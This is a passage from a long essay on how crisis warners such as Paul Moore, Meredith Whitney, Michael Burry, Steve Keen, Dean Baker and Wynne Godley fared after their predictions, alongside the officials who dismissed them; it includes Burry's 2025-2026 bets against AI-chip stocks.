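Moore's employer, HBOS, was formed in 2001 when the Halifax and the Bank of Scotland merged, and it was growing fast. Moore, a barrister and former partner in the accountancy firm KPMG, became its head of group regulatory risk in 2002. He had to check whether the bank was obeying the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the main British financial regulator. He reported that the bank's sales culture had got ahead of its controls. In a later memorandum, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2009), he wrote that he knew the bank "was going too fast (and told them)".

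Moore learned on November 8, 2004, that he would lose his job, according to the BBC's *Making sense of the Crosby case* (2009). The chief executive, James Crosby, who by then had also sat on the FSA's board for eleven months, dismissed him. Positive Money, a campaign group, says that HBOS replaced Moore with someone who had no relevant experience.

Moore complained to the FSA, which asked KPMG, HBOS's own auditor, to investigate. KPMG found no evidence that HBOS had dismissed him because of his warning, The Independent reported, and the FSA accepted that the bank's changes to its risk department were appropriate. HBOS settled his claim for unfair dismissal on terms that required him to keep quiet. But after rejecting Moore's complaint, the FSA reached a similar view of the bank, writing to HBOS in June 2006 that there were "still control issues" and that its growth strategy "posed risks to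 the whole group".

HBOS nearly collapsed in the autumn of 2008 and Lloyds took it over, but the merged bank needed £17 billion of public money. On February 10, 2009, the House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned HBOS's former chairman, Lord Stevenson, and Crosby's successor as chief executive, Andy Hornby (Treasury Committee, *Oral Evidence*, 2009). Moore broke his silence in a written submission, which Kamakura's *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* reproduces. He named Crosby as the "original architect" of a strategy to "grow assets at all costs", and said that Crosby had dismissed him for raising the alarm.

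Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, denied Moore's allegations and resigned from the regulator the next day. In a statement on February 12, the Financial Services Authority (2009) maintained that it and KPMG had fully investigated Moore's claims at the time and found the bank's changes appropriate.

In 2012 Parliament set up a commission on banking standards, and Moore gave evidence again. He described executives who threatened and swore at colleagues for examining risks, according to News Sniffer's *HBOS executives 'threatened' colleagues who questioned risk-taking*. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that he also told the commission that risk managers should not have to report to the executives responsible for growth, and that banks had not learned the lesson.

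In its April 2013 report on HBOS, the commission put the main responsibility on Crosby, Hornby and Stevenson. It called Crosby the architect of the strategy that led to disaster, which was close to the phrase Moore had used four years earlier. It also found that the bank's risk managers had too little status to restrain the people doing the lending. Crosby then asked to give up his knighthood and surrendered 30 percent of his pension.

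The commission's findings only partly supported Moore. He was right that HBOS was growing too fast and that nobody inside could slow it down. But his best-known complaint was about how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while the largest losses, about £25 billion, came from lending to companies, mostly in property. He does not seem to have identified the loans that would cause the bank to fail.

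### Rank and independence

Rajan and White had most of their standing before anyone knew they were right. Rajan won the American Finance Association's first Fischer Black Prize, for the leading finance researcher under 40, in January 2003, and was already the IMF's chief economist when he spoke at Jackson Hole. Kaushik Basu, Rajan's predecessor as chief economic adviser in Delhi, is not known for having predicted the crisis, yet he became chief economist of the World Bank. An Indian economist with a chair at a leading American university could evidently rise that far without a famous warning. The warning probably made Rajan better known to investors and newspaper readers, which may have helped when he had to calm the currency markets. Retired central bankers often get committee posts like White's.

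Moore also held a senior post, only one level below the board, and had been a partner in a large accountancy firm. But he was not independent of the man he was criticising, a chief executive who had the power to get rid of him. Nobody at the Federal Reserve could dismiss Rajan from the IMF, and he had a professorship to return to. White's department published its doubts about Greenspan for years, and he left the BIS only when he retired. Rajan and White were also criticising a system and a doctrine, while Moore was telling the chief executive that his own strategy was dangerous.

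Removing Crosby was much easier than restoring Moore would have been. As deputy chairman of a regulator, Crosby needed the public's confidence, and after HBOS failed he could hardly keep it once people knew that he had dismissed the bank's head of regulatory risk. Nobody had to decide whether KPMG had been right about the reasons for the dismissal. Moore needed an employer, but his old bank no longer existed as a separate company, and he had already settled his legal claim. Hiring him might have been a good decision for another bank, but its managers would have had a say in it, and he would have been overseeing them after denouncing his previous managers in Parliament.

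Moore was 50 when he gave his evidence, young enough to work in banking for another fifteen years. The Independent described him that week as "relishing the limelight". In 2015 he published a memoir, *Crash Bank Wallop*.

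## Meredith Whitney and Michael Burry: what later predictions did to two market reputations

Paul Moore lost his banking career over his warning, but in the same crisis Meredith Whitney became the best-known bank analyst in America and Michael Burry made a fortune. Both kept making public predictions that anyone could compare with prices. One of Whitney's failed in 2011 and badly damaged her reputation. Several of Burry's also failed, but he now has a bigger audience than ever.

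### Whitney on Citigroup

Whitney worked for CIBC World Markets, the investment arm of a Canadian bank. On October 31, 2007, she and a colleague, Carla Krawiec, cut their rating of Citigroup, the largest US bank by assets, because they worried that it had too little capital to absorb losses. According to MarketWatch's *Citigroup shares drop* (2007), they wrote that Citigroup had spent $26 billion on acquisitions and taken more than $6 billion in charges since 2006 while raising its dividend. It was paying out more in dividends than it earned, so it could not rebuild its capital from profits. Whitney thought it might have to find more than $30 billion by selling assets, raising new capital or cutting the dividend.

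Citigroup's shares fell 6.9 percent the next day, the S&P 500 fell 2.6 percent, and Whitney said she had received several death threats, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Death Threats Against Analyst who Downgraded Citigroup*. She was only partly responsible for the fall. American Banker's *Banks Dive as Street Eyes Rates, Capital, Contagion* reported that traders were also starting to doubt that the Federal Reserve would help the market in December.

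Peel (2007) recounts that rival analysts denounced Whitney's claims. But within days Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, resigned, and the bank expected another $8 billion to $11 billion of write-downs. Citigroup also disclosed that both its main capital ratios had been below its own targets at the end of September. In January, when news emerged that the bank was about to cut its dividend, Calculated Risk (2008), in *WSJ*, reminded readers of the threats against her. Citigroup cut the dividend the next day.

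Few warnings from that period came true so quickly, but Whitney's was narrower than people later remembered. The Los Angeles Times' *Municipal bonds thrive after predictions of disaster* (2011) says she shot to fame by predicting the 2008 financial crisis, but she became famous for a judgement about one bank's capital and dividend. Euromoney's *Meredith Whitney, CIBC World Markets analyst* says her commentaries played a key role in Prince's fall. By 2009 she had her own research firm.

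### The municipal bond forecast

On December 19, 2010, Whitney told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that she was certain there would be a "spate" of defaults on *municipal bonds*, the debts of American states, cities and other public bodies. When the interviewer asked how many, she replied, "You could see 50 sizable defaults, 50 to 100 sizable defaults, more," according to Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, and said they would amount to hundreds of billions of dollars. She added that it would be "something to worry about within the next 12 months".

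InvestmentNews' *Has Meredith Whitney lost the muni bond plot?* (2011) pointed out that the record for municipal defaults in one year was $8.2 billion, set in 2008. Even $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, would have been 24 times that amount.

Specialists had good reasons to doubt Whitney's forecast. The Los Angeles Times (2010) noted that 21 states did not let their cities file for bankruptcy. Defaulting would not have saved many cities much money either, because their largest obligations were employee pensions and health care. Whitney had also not named any borrower she expected to fail. California's treasurer, who had bonds to sell and therefore a reason to reassure investors, called the forecast "apocalyptic arm-waving".

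Many investors took Whitney seriously anyway. They withdrew about $14 billion from municipal bond funds between December 22 and February 2, according to *Meredith Whitney was right* (McDonald, 2012). McDonald also mentions that returns in the last quarter of 2010 were the lowest in 16 years, but Whitney can't have caused much of that, since she spoke less than two weeks before the quarter ended.

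The wave of defaults did not come in 2011, when defaults amounted to a few billion dollars. Municipal bonds returned more than 10 percent that year, so people who sold because of her missed that gain. Detroit went bankrupt in 2013 owing about $18 billion, and Puerto Rico, which owed about $70 billion, stopped paying many of its creditors in 2016. Her defenders can reasonably say that she had noticed a real weakness in public finances, but these two defaults together fall well short of her figure, and both came long after her 12 months were up.

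Whitney made things worse when she defended herself. Two days after the broadcast, she stood by her forecast and warned of social unrest, according to the CNBC report *Meredith Whitney*. She later told Bloomberg Radio, "I never said that there would be hundreds of billions of defaults", and denied ever giving a precise estimate for a specific period. In *Meredith Whitney's muni denial doesn't jibe with what ran on 60 Minutes*, Mysak compared her denial with the broadcast, in which she had given both the amount and the period.

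In 2013 Whitney gave up her research firm to start a hedge fund, Kenbelle Capital, but its main backer soon wanted its money back, and the fund closed within about two years. New hedge funds often fail, so it is hard to know how much her municipal forecast contributed. She later returned to research, and some journalists still call her the "Oracle of Wall Street".

### How Burry bet against mortgages

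Burry trained as a doctor, then left medicine and founded the hedge fund Scion Capital in 2000. He began to worry about housing in 2003, when lenders revived *interest-only* mortgages, which let borrowers repay none of the loan at first. Sellers of mortgage securities have to file documents describing the loans inside them, but few investors read these closely. Burry did, looking for the securities with the worst loans.

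He then needed a way to profit if those loans failed. In *Betting on the Blind Side*, an extract from *The Big Short*, Lewis (2010) describes how Burry used credit default swaps, which let him insure securities he did not own. Suppose insurance on $100 million of mortgage securities costs $2 million a year. If the securities become worthless, the buyer collects $100 million. If they keep their value, he loses only the premiums, but he has to pay them every year while he waits for the securities to fail.

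In letters to clients in 2005 and 2006, Burry predicted that the mortgage market would melt down in the second half of 2007, according to the article reprinted in RealClearMarkets' *I Saw a Looming Crisis, Why Not the Fed?* (2010). He was right almost to the month, but the swaps lost money for a while before then, and some of his investors demanded their cash back. He refused to let them withdraw the money tied up in the swaps. The trade eventually made $100 million for him and more than $700 million for his investors, according to NDTV Profit's *The Man Who Called the 2008 Crash Has Turned Bullish*.

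Before the crash, Burry told his clients but not the public or a regulator, so strictly speaking he was not a warner. He also had a good reason to keep quiet while buying, since other buyers would have pushed up the price of the insurance.

### "Statistical illusion"

This weakens the complaint Burry made in April 2010. In *I Saw the Crisis Coming. Why Didn't the Fed?* (Burry, 2010), he wondered why nobody in Washington had shown interest in how he reached his conclusions. Greenspan had just said that everybody missed the bubble. When the television interviewer Al Hunt asked him about Burry, Greenspan called Burry's insights a "statistical illusion". Burry took this to mean that he might just be a very lucky coin flipper.

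Officials could hardly have consulted Burry in 2006, when few people outside his firm and the banks he traded with knew what he thought. The complaint is fairer about the years after the crash, when anyone trying to prevent another crisis could have learned something from which documents he had read and which loans he had expected to fail. Greenspan had a point too, because when thousands of fund managers make bets, a few will be spectacularly right by chance. But Burry had given his reasons and a date in advance, and few investors who were right by luck can show that they did the same. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission did interview him later that spring.

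Burry also thought officials had done more than overlook the danger. In an account published by his medical school, Vanderbilt University (2011), he recalled that Greenspan had suggested in 2004 that borrowers were making too little use of new kinds of adjustable-rate mortgage. He wrote that the Federal Reserve had the authority to block reckless lending but lacked the will to use it.

### After "The Big Short"

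Lewis's book came out in March 2010 and spent 28 weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list. The 2015 film adaptation, with Christian Bale as Burry, earned $133 million at the box office. It made Burry a celebrity for a trade he had begun ten years earlier. Within weeks he told *New York* magazine that he saw another financial crisis looming, according to Mises Wire's *What Does Michael Burry Say About Today's Economy and Investment Scene?*

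Burry's results were much better before he was famous. According to HeadTopics' *Überraschung*, a German news summary, Scion gained almost 500 percent between 2000 and 2008, but his later funds did far worse because he was often wrong about the market. The table lists some of his best-known public calls. The results for calls since November 2025 come from Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry's Substack Turns One*, which followed them to early November 2026.

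| Date | Call | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Another financial crisis is looming | No crisis on the scale of 2008 has followed |
| June 2021 | The "mother of all crashes" is coming | Partly right: cryptocurrencies and many fashionable shares fell heavily in 2022, but the wider market recovered |
| January 2023 | "Sell" | Wrong: the S&P 500 rose about 17 percent by the end of the year |
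| November 2025 | Buy Lululemon, Molina Healthcare, Shift4 Payments and Fannie Mae, and hold them for at least three to five years | Down 22 percent after a year, while the S&P 500 rose 11 percent, but his deadline is years away |
| November 2025 | Bets against Nvidia and Palantir | Down 2 percent and 14 percent, before further heavy falls at Nvidia |
| January 2026 | Bet against Oracle | Down 40 percent |
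| April 2026 | Bet against the Nasdaq 100 index | A fund that tracks it rose 4.6 percent, though technology shares fell later in November |
| April 2026 | Buy Adobe, Autodesk and Veeva | Up 37 percent on average, mostly because Veeva nearly doubled |

Burry can lose money even when a share price falls as he predicted, because he often bets with put options, which can still expire worthless. He said he spent $9.2 million on his 2025 bet against Palantir. The $912 million cited in news reports was the value of the shares involved. To break even when the options expired in 2027, he needed Palantir to fall to $48.16, about 73 percent below its price in early November 2026. He later changed the position, so outsiders cannot tell how it turned out.

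Options also let him be wrong often. If an option expires worthless, he loses only what he paid for it, and one large gain can cover many such losses. A reader who sold all his shares in January 2023 had no such protection.

### The AI bubble

In November 2025 Burry closed his second fund, Scion Asset Management, and started a newsletter called *Cassandra Unchained*, after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed. It cost $39 a month and had more than 21,000 subscribers on its first full day, according to *Michael Burry launches Substack newsletter after closing hedge fund* (2025). A year later it had more than 342,000 subscribers, some of whom may not pay.

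In his first posts, Burry argued that technology companies were building far more computing capacity than they could use profitably. He compared Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with Cisco, which sold network equipment during the internet boom of the 1990s (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*). Cisco was a real business and survived, but its shares lost more than 80 percent of their value after 2000.

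Burry also accused the big buyers of AI chips of exaggerating their profits through *depreciation*, the practice of spreading the cost of equipment over the years it is expected to last. A company that buys $6 billion of chips and expects them to last six years records a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the cost should be $2 billion a year, so the company's profits look $1 billion too high in each of those years. Burry estimated that companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Blundell (2026) in *The "Big Short" Guy Who Called (And Cashed In On) The 2008*.

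Such estimates depend heavily on how long the chips last. Blundell reports Burry's estimate that Oracle could overstate its earnings by nearly 27 percent, while IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry's Brutal Take On Palantir* gives his figure as up to 62 percent.

His third charge was *circular financing*, in which Nvidia puts money into AI companies that then buy its chips. Nvidia replied to his criticisms in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia said that chips it had released in 2020 were still in heavy use, and that its investments were small compared with its revenue. Burry answered, "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco", according to The American Bazaar. So he was accusing Nvidia of being the overvalued centre of a boom, not of fraud like Madoff's.

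Prices went against some of these bets for months. In August 2026 Burry bet against Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing power, after its shares had more than tripled that year. He also warned of a possible market drop like the one in 1987, according to finanzen.at's *The Big Short's Michael Burry Predicts a Possible 1987-Style Drop* (2026). By late November no day had matched October 19, 1987, when US shares lost more than a fifth of their value. But by November 19 Nebius had fallen about 66 percent from its peak, and Nvidia about 39 percent from its October high. Burry wrote that day, "I tried to warn you all," according to IBTimes UK's *'I Tried to Warn You All'*.

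The next day, Reuters reported that the SEC was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026). *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) described the same inquiry. In its memo a year earlier, Nvidia had told analysts that it knew of no SEC investigation, according to The Deep Dive's *Nvidia Answers Michael Burry's Claims With Detailed Accounting*. The inquiry has not established any wrongdoing, and it isn't clear which accounts the SEC is looking at. Burry said the agency lacked the resources "to do much".

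Nvidia's shares had other reasons to fall. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just left amid a scandal, and the company expected lower profit margins, though its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Burry maintained that the trouble began in the business. Kollmann writes in *Michael Burry Says WSJ Missed the Real Nvidia Story* that Burry's evidence was a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing billions of dollars for customers who could not afford its chips. If the report is accurate, it supports Burry's worry about financing better than the share price does.

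He also pointed out that customers were taking 64 days to pay Nvidia instead of 60. Nvidia attributed this to the timing of shipments and longer payment terms for some customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Nvidia And The Next AI Trade*. A four-day difference is weak evidence. His claim about depreciation should be judged by whether companies have to replace or write off their chips early, since a fall in share prices would not settle it.

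By late November, Burry had sold his last options against the Nasdaq 100 and called himself "temporarily almost entirely long", meaning nearly all his open positions were bets on rising prices. About a quarter of his portfolio was in cash. AskTraders' *Michael Burry Says He Is Short Apple, JPMorgan and Other 'Safe' Stocks* has since reported that he is betting against ten widely owned companies. Readers who rely on his warnings also need to keep track of these reversals.

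Burry thinks investors have paid too much for data centres and that some companies overstate their profits. Neither claim is about whether AI is dangerous. A system could be dangerous and still lose money for its owners, so a crash in Nvidia's shares would not be evidence about whether AI can escape human control.

### Why Burry kept his audience

One possible reason is that Whitney's claim was easier to check, but the other cases count against this explanation. She gave a number, an amount and a deadline, so journalists could return to her forecast on its anniversary, as the *Los Angeles Times* did when it announced that it was "reckoning time". Burry's January 2023 advice to sell was at least as clear, and it looked wrong within weeks. Roubini also stayed famous after forecasts with specific dates failed.

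How they handled their mistakes probably mattered too. Two months after saying "sell", Burry admitted he had been wrong, while Whitney denied saying things that CBS had on tape. She had also tied her reputation to one enormous forecast in a market where she had little expertise, whereas Burry makes so many predictions that people soon forget any one of them.

Another explanation, that Burry's profit proved his sincerity, has two weaknesses. He certainly believed in his mortgage trade, since he risked his career on it, but he was presumably just as sincere in 2023. A profit can also make people suspicious. SEC examiners distrusted Markopolos because he hoped for a reward, and his deal with a hedge fund gave GE an easy way to attack him. Burry is open to a similar objection now, because his bets may gain if his readers sell. He also earns money from his warnings. At the annual price of $379,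 his first 21,000 subscribers would bring in about $8 million a year if they all paid.

Burry's profit helped him more by making him independent. With $100 million of his own, he could be wrong for years without needing anyone to hire him. Whitney's firm sold her judgement to investors, who could stop paying for it.

The film *The Big Short* is the best explanation for the size of Burry's audience. Articles about his latest bets still introduce him through it, and they usually mention 2008 but not his January 2023 prediction. Whitney got some of the same publicity because Lewis's book opens with her report on Citigroup, but by the time the film came out, people also remembered her failed forecast about municipal bonds. That forecast was as easy to describe as her Citigroup call, and millions of people had heard her make it on television.

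A film can bring a warner attention without making people trust him with their money. Writing Partners' *Michael Burry launches newsletter to lay out his AI bubble views* (2025) reported that Burry had 1.6 million followers on X. His fund managed only about $155 million in 2024, though he may not have wanted to manage more.

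## The other warners, the officials who dismissed them, and what separates the cases

Michael Burry and Meredith Whitney owe part of their fame to a best-selling book, and most other well-known warners had a documentary, a prize or a parliamentary hearing. A fairer sample would include people who had none of these. The best available sample comes from Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen. In 2009 he searched for people who had publicly predicted the crisis and could explain why they expected it.

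### Bezemer's twelve

Bezemer was answering officials who said that nobody could have known. In December 2008, for example, Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said, "I do not know anyone who predicted this course of events." Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, counted forecasters only if they met four conditions:

1. They gave some account of how they had reached their conclusions.
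2. They predicted a recession as well as a fall in house prices, and explained how one would lead to the other.
3. They made the prediction themselves, in public, so that nobody had to take a later claim on trust.
4. They gave some indication of when it would happen.

Twelve people passed. Rajan failed because he gave no hint in his 2005 paper of when trouble might start, and White's colleague Borio failed for the same reason. John Talbott, a former investment banker who had written two books about the housing bubble, failed because he only hinted at how it would affect the wider economy.

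The timing condition was loose. Fred Harrison, a British writer on land and property, put the turning point at the end of 2007 or early 2008, and UK house prices began to fall in November 2007. Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, was predicting as early as 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future". He was much more definite by the summer of 2006, when the US market was already turning.

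Bezemer finished his list in June 2009, before most of the prizes and appointments, so later rewards could not affect who was on it, but existing fame could. He wrote that all but one of the twelve were known around the world, which seems exaggerated for Eric Janszen, the founder of an investment website.

### Did accounting models help?

Bezemer argued that the twelve were not just lucky, because they all took debt into account. Lending pushes up asset prices, which then support more lending, as in White's account of a boom. Meanwhile, a growing share of people's income goes to interest and repayments. Once lending slows, spending falls too, even if house prices have barely dropped.

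The most careful version of this idea came from Wynne Godley, a British economist at the Levy Economics Institute in New York state. His models worked like a set of accounts, in which all money comes from somewhere and goes somewhere. Lavoie and Zezza, in *Sound Accounting and Uncompromising Vision*, give the equation at the centre of his work:

Private balance + public balance + foreign balance = 0

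Each balance is what a group receives minus what it spends. Suppose the government takes in 1 percent of GDP more than it spends, and foreigners earn 4 percent of GDP more from the country than they spend there. The country's households and firms must then spend 5 percent of GDP more than they receive, roughly as Americans did in 2000. They can do this only by borrowing or using up savings, so they cannot do it indefinitely.

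Official forecasters mostly used *equilibrium models*, in which the economy returns to balance after each disturbance. Bezemer examined one that American policymakers used. It had about 600 variables, but the only financial variables in its outline were the money supply and interest rates. In the newspaper article *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, Bezemer (2009) concluded that official models had missed the crisis "by design" because they left out debt.

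He was right about that, but it doesn't follow that accounting models are good at predicting crises. Only two of the twelve used a mathematical model, and Keen's *Predicting the ‘Global Financial Crisis’* names them as Godley and Keen himself. Keen also classes five of the twelve, including Roubini and Robert Shiller of Yale, as neoclassical economists, the mainstream school whose models Bezemer was criticising. Economists could evidently see the danger without leaving that school.

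Most of the twelve shared a worry about debt, but so did plenty of other people. Fabius Maximus' blog post *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* (2014) calls general warnings about debt "common as dirt".

This makes the missing false alarms a serious problem for the survey. Bezemer expected lucky guesses to rest on all sorts of theories, so he thought correct forecasts based on similar reasoning were probably more than luck. But he looked for similar reasoning only among people who had been right. If 240 commentators were worried about debt and each had a 5 percent chance of naming roughly the right years by accident, we would expect twelve lucky forecasts, all based on worries about debt.

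Equitable Growth's *Must-read* quotes the economist Paul Krugman's advice to ask anyone who claims to have predicted the crisis "how many other crises he predicted that didn't end up happening". Roubini predicted at least one, the run on the dollar. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *macroeconomics predicted the wrong crisis*, a large group of influential economists also predicted a crisis that never came, and their warnings distracted people from the real one.

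### What became of the twelve

The survey is more useful for following people's careers, since for that purpose it matters less why they were right.

| Warner | Position when warning | By about 2012 | By 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Baker | Co-director of a Washington think tank | Third place in the Revere Award for economists who warned of the crisis | Economist at the same think tank |
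| Wynne Godley | Scholar at the Levy Institute | Died in 2010 | Other economists use his method, and an annual lecture bears his name |
| Fred Harrison | Writer on UK property | No major honour or office | Known among property investors for his theory of an 18-year cycle |
| Michael Hudson | Professor in Missouri | Revere finalist | Books and interviews on debt |
| Eric Janszen | Investor and website founder | Another book | Little public attention |
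| Steve Keen | Associate professor in Sydney | Revere winner, with a research grant | Research paid for by supporters, and an honorary post in London |
| Jakob Brøchner Madsen | Professor in Copenhagen | Revere finalist, in last place | Academic career in Australia |
| Jens Kjaer Sørensen | Madsen's graduate student | No known public reward | No known public reward |
| Kurt Richebächer | Newsletter writer | Died in August 2007 | Little remembered |
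| Nouriel Roubini | Professor in New York | World fame | Still famous, with consulting and investment work |
| Peter Schiff | Stockbroker | Frequent television guest | Large online audience for his advice to buy gold |
| Robert Shiller | Professor at Yale | Widely quoted on house prices | Nobel prize in economics, shared in 2013 |

None of the twelve appears to have held a government post with decision-making power since the crisis. Two ran for office and lost, Schiff in 2010 for the Republican nomination for a US Senate seat and Keen in 2022 for the Australian Senate.

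Shiller's Nobel prize is the highest honour any of the twelve received, but the committee gave it for research on asset prices that he had begun about thirty years earlier, so he might well have won it without his warning. Two of the twelve died too soon to benefit much, and at least four others, Harrison, Janszen, Madsen and Sørensen, remained almost unknown to the public. On this evidence, a correct and well-argued warning usually brings only modest attention.

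**Steve Keen** began warning about Australian household debt on radio in December 2005. He won the Revere Award in May 2010 with 1,152 votes, twice as many as the runner-up, Roubini. According to *Keen, Roubini and Baker win Revere Award for Economics* (Levy, 2010), about 2,500 people voted, mostly economists who subscribed to the *Real-World Economics Review*. The journal is hostile to mainstream economics, so the award came largely from people who already agreed with him.

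His forecasts for his own country were poor. In December 2006 he said that Australia might already be in recession. Bezemer supported him by citing official forecasts that the Australian economy would shrink in 2009. The economy grew that year, and Australia was one of the few rich countries to avoid a recession.

In November 2008 Keen made a bet with Rory Robertson, a strategist at the Australian bank Macquarie. NZ Herald reported that Keen expected Australian house prices to fall by 40 percent within five years. The loser would walk from Canberra to the top of Australia's highest mountain in a T-shirt admitting he had been "hopelessly wrong". By February 2010 prices had fallen only 5.5 percent since the start of the crisis, according to REB's *Strong house prices force professor to walk* (2010), and Keen agreed to make the walk of more than 200 kilometres.

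He did not agree that his forecast had failed. *House prices* (McIntyre, 2011) reported that he was still sure prices would fall, and that he said people had ignored his actual time frame of 10 to 15 years. According to InvestSMART, a recording supports his claim about the time frame, although he also said at the same event that he saw the whole process "taking about five years". Even the longer time frame ended in November 2023, when Australian house prices were far higher than in 2008.

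Keen's university closed its economics programme in 2013. He moved to Kingston University in London and later began living on contributions from supporters. Regulators adopted a statistic much like one he had publicised for years, but they got it from Borio's group at the BIS. Under international bank rules agreed in 2010, they are supposed to compare the ratio of private credit to GDP with its trend when they decide how much extra capital banks need.

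**Dean Baker** called the rise in American house prices a bubble in August 2002, earlier than almost anyone. In early 2004 he offered $1,000 for the best essay arguing that there was no bubble, and a researcher at the Federal Reserve won. That May he sold his own flat in Washington, about eighteen months before prices in his neighbourhood peaked. In November 2006 he predicted that US output would shrink by 0.7 percent in 2007. Output grew by about 2 percent that year, and the recession began in December.

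He was therefore right about the cause and roughly a year early about the recession. He received no appointment after the change of president in 2009, though it might have helped him because he was on the political left. In 2007 he had proposed letting people who lost their homes to foreclosure stay on as tenants. Fannie Mae, by then under government control, introduced a limited version two years later.

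**Wynne Godley** had the best claim to a method others could use. In April 2007, he and his colleagues put the official US budget forecasts into their model and found that the forecasts could come true only if household borrowing reached 14 percent of GDP by 2010. The team called this "wildly implausible" and expected growth to fall almost to zero. Schlefer (2013) says in *Embracing Wynne Godley, an Economist Who Modeled the Crisis* that they badly underestimated the recession.

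His co-author Gennaro Zezza admitted to Schlefer that if people had stayed optimistic in 2007, the borrowing could have gone on for another one to three years. Bezemer had claimed that such models show when the breaking point will come, but Zezza's concession suggests they can show that something has to stop but not when.

Godley died on May 13, 2010, the day the Revere results came out. His ideas have spread since then. Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* and Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, borrowed from his approach, and Bank of England staff published a model of this type in 2016. In September 2026 Lavoie and Zezza reported that researchers were using the method to study climate risk and government debt, and that the fourth annual conference on it would meet in Paris that November. Both men worked with Godley, so they are not neutral. Charles Goodhart of the London School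 of Economics admired the models' realism but called them a "gallant failure" because they could not describe what happens in a crisis.

### The officials who had been wrong

Lawrence Summers opposed Born in 1998 and belittled Rajan's argument in 2005. In January 2009, four months after Lehman Brothers failed, he became director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates the US president's economic policy. In his two years there, he worked on financial reform, including the kind of swaps rules he had earlier helped to prevent.

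In 2013 President Obama was considering Summers for chairman of the Federal Reserve, but Summers withdrew after several Democratic senators made clear they would oppose him, partly because of his role in deregulation. Janet Yellen got the post instead. Noahpinion's *Why can't economists predict financial crises?* points out that in 2007 Yellen, like Bernanke, had expected the economy to slow gently. But she had not fought Born, so the senators seem to have opposed Summers more for his policies than for a bad forecast.

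Summers then became a successful warner himself. In February 2021 he said President Biden's spending plans could cause inflation unlike any in a generation, while Baker was among those who thought the danger exaggerated. Inflation passed 9 percent in June 2022. That summer Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the government needed, consulted Summers before agreeing to a major spending bill. Few of the people who were right about 2008 ever won that kind of trust from someone with a decision to make. Summers was soon wrong again, when he said bringing inflation down would take years of high unemployment.

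He joined OpenAI's board in 2023. In November 2025 he left it and withdrew from public life after Congress released his friendly correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which damaged him far more than his views on derivatives had.

Gary Gensler handled his mistake differently. At his 2009 confirmation hearing to lead the CFTC, he said that he and others at the Treasury should have done more to regulate derivatives. Senator Bernie Sanders delayed the appointment because of that history, but Gensler took office in May. He then pressed Congress for strict rules on swaps and spent more than three years putting them into effect. Biden made him chairman of the SEC, where he served from 2021 until January 2025.

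Gensler had played a junior part in the decision against Born, so he had less to defend than Summers or Greenspan. He had also worked at Goldman Sachs and the Treasury, and few people who shared Born's views knew the market as well from the inside. He had since changed his mind, and Obama probably found it easier to appoint him than to bring back Born, even though she had been right.

Greenspan retired in January 2006, so he had no office to lose when he told Congress in October 2008 that he was in "shocked disbelief". His reputation suffered badly. *Dynamite Prize Results* (Levy, 2010) announced that he had won a mock award for the economist most responsible for the crisis, ahead of Milton Friedman and Summers. More than 7,500 people voted, according to Dollars & Sense's *Greenspan Wins Dynamite Prize*. The same journal's Revere Award, three months later, drew only a third as many voters,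 so even the readers most sympathetic to the warners were more eager to assign blame than credit.

Paulson & Co., a hedge fund that had made billions by betting against subprime mortgages, hired Greenspan as an adviser in January 2008. Stevens, who knew of no one who had predicted the crisis, ran Australia's central bank until 2016 and later became chairman of Macquarie. Bernanke got a second term at the Federal Reserve and shared a Nobel prize in 2022 for his research on bank failures in the Great Depression.

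These men lost some respect by being wrong but very little power, partly because almost everyone in their position had made the same mistake. A president who refused to appoint anyone who had missed the crisis would have had few experienced people to choose from. The officials also had long careers in which this was one error among many decisions, whereas most of the warners were known for a single prediction.

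### The cases side by side

This table lists the best-known warners with Keen, Baker and Godley. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially in the last column.

| Warner | Attention | Honours | Office | Adoption of the remedy | Trust in later warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roubini | Very high and lasting | Mostly magazine rankings | None since 2008 | Little that was distinctively his | Mixed |
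| Born | High around 2009 | Profile in Courage Award | Seat on the crisis inquiry | Most of it, in 2010 | Hardly tested |
| Markopolos | High | No major award | None | Nearly all of his whistleblower plan | High among investors in 2019, but probably misplaced |
| Rajan | High | Prize for a book on the crisis | Central bank governor for three years | Partial, mostly in Europe | Acted on his own warnings in India, but had little effect abroad |
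| White | Moderate | No major award | Chair of an advisory committee | Half: tighter bank rules, but not higher interest rates | Low |
| Moore | Brief | No major award | None | Partial | Hardly tested |
| Whitney | High until 2011 | No major award | None | None proposed | High in 2010, then low |
| Burry | Very high, and higher since the film | No major award | None | None proposed | Many readers, with mixed results |
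| Keen | Moderate | Revere Award | None | None traceable to him | Low after the bet |
| Baker | Moderate | Third in the Revere Award | None | Small | Low |
| Godley | Mostly after his death | Annual lecture | None | Method in use, mainly among researchers | Died before a fair test |

Moore's entry for adoption refers to a rule that might have protected him in 2004. Since 2014, European law has barred large banks from removing their head of risk without the approval of the directors who supervise the executives, and Britain adopted the rule too. Many inquiries had recommended giving risk managers more authority before the rule was introduced, so Moore can claim only a small part of the credit.

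### What separates them

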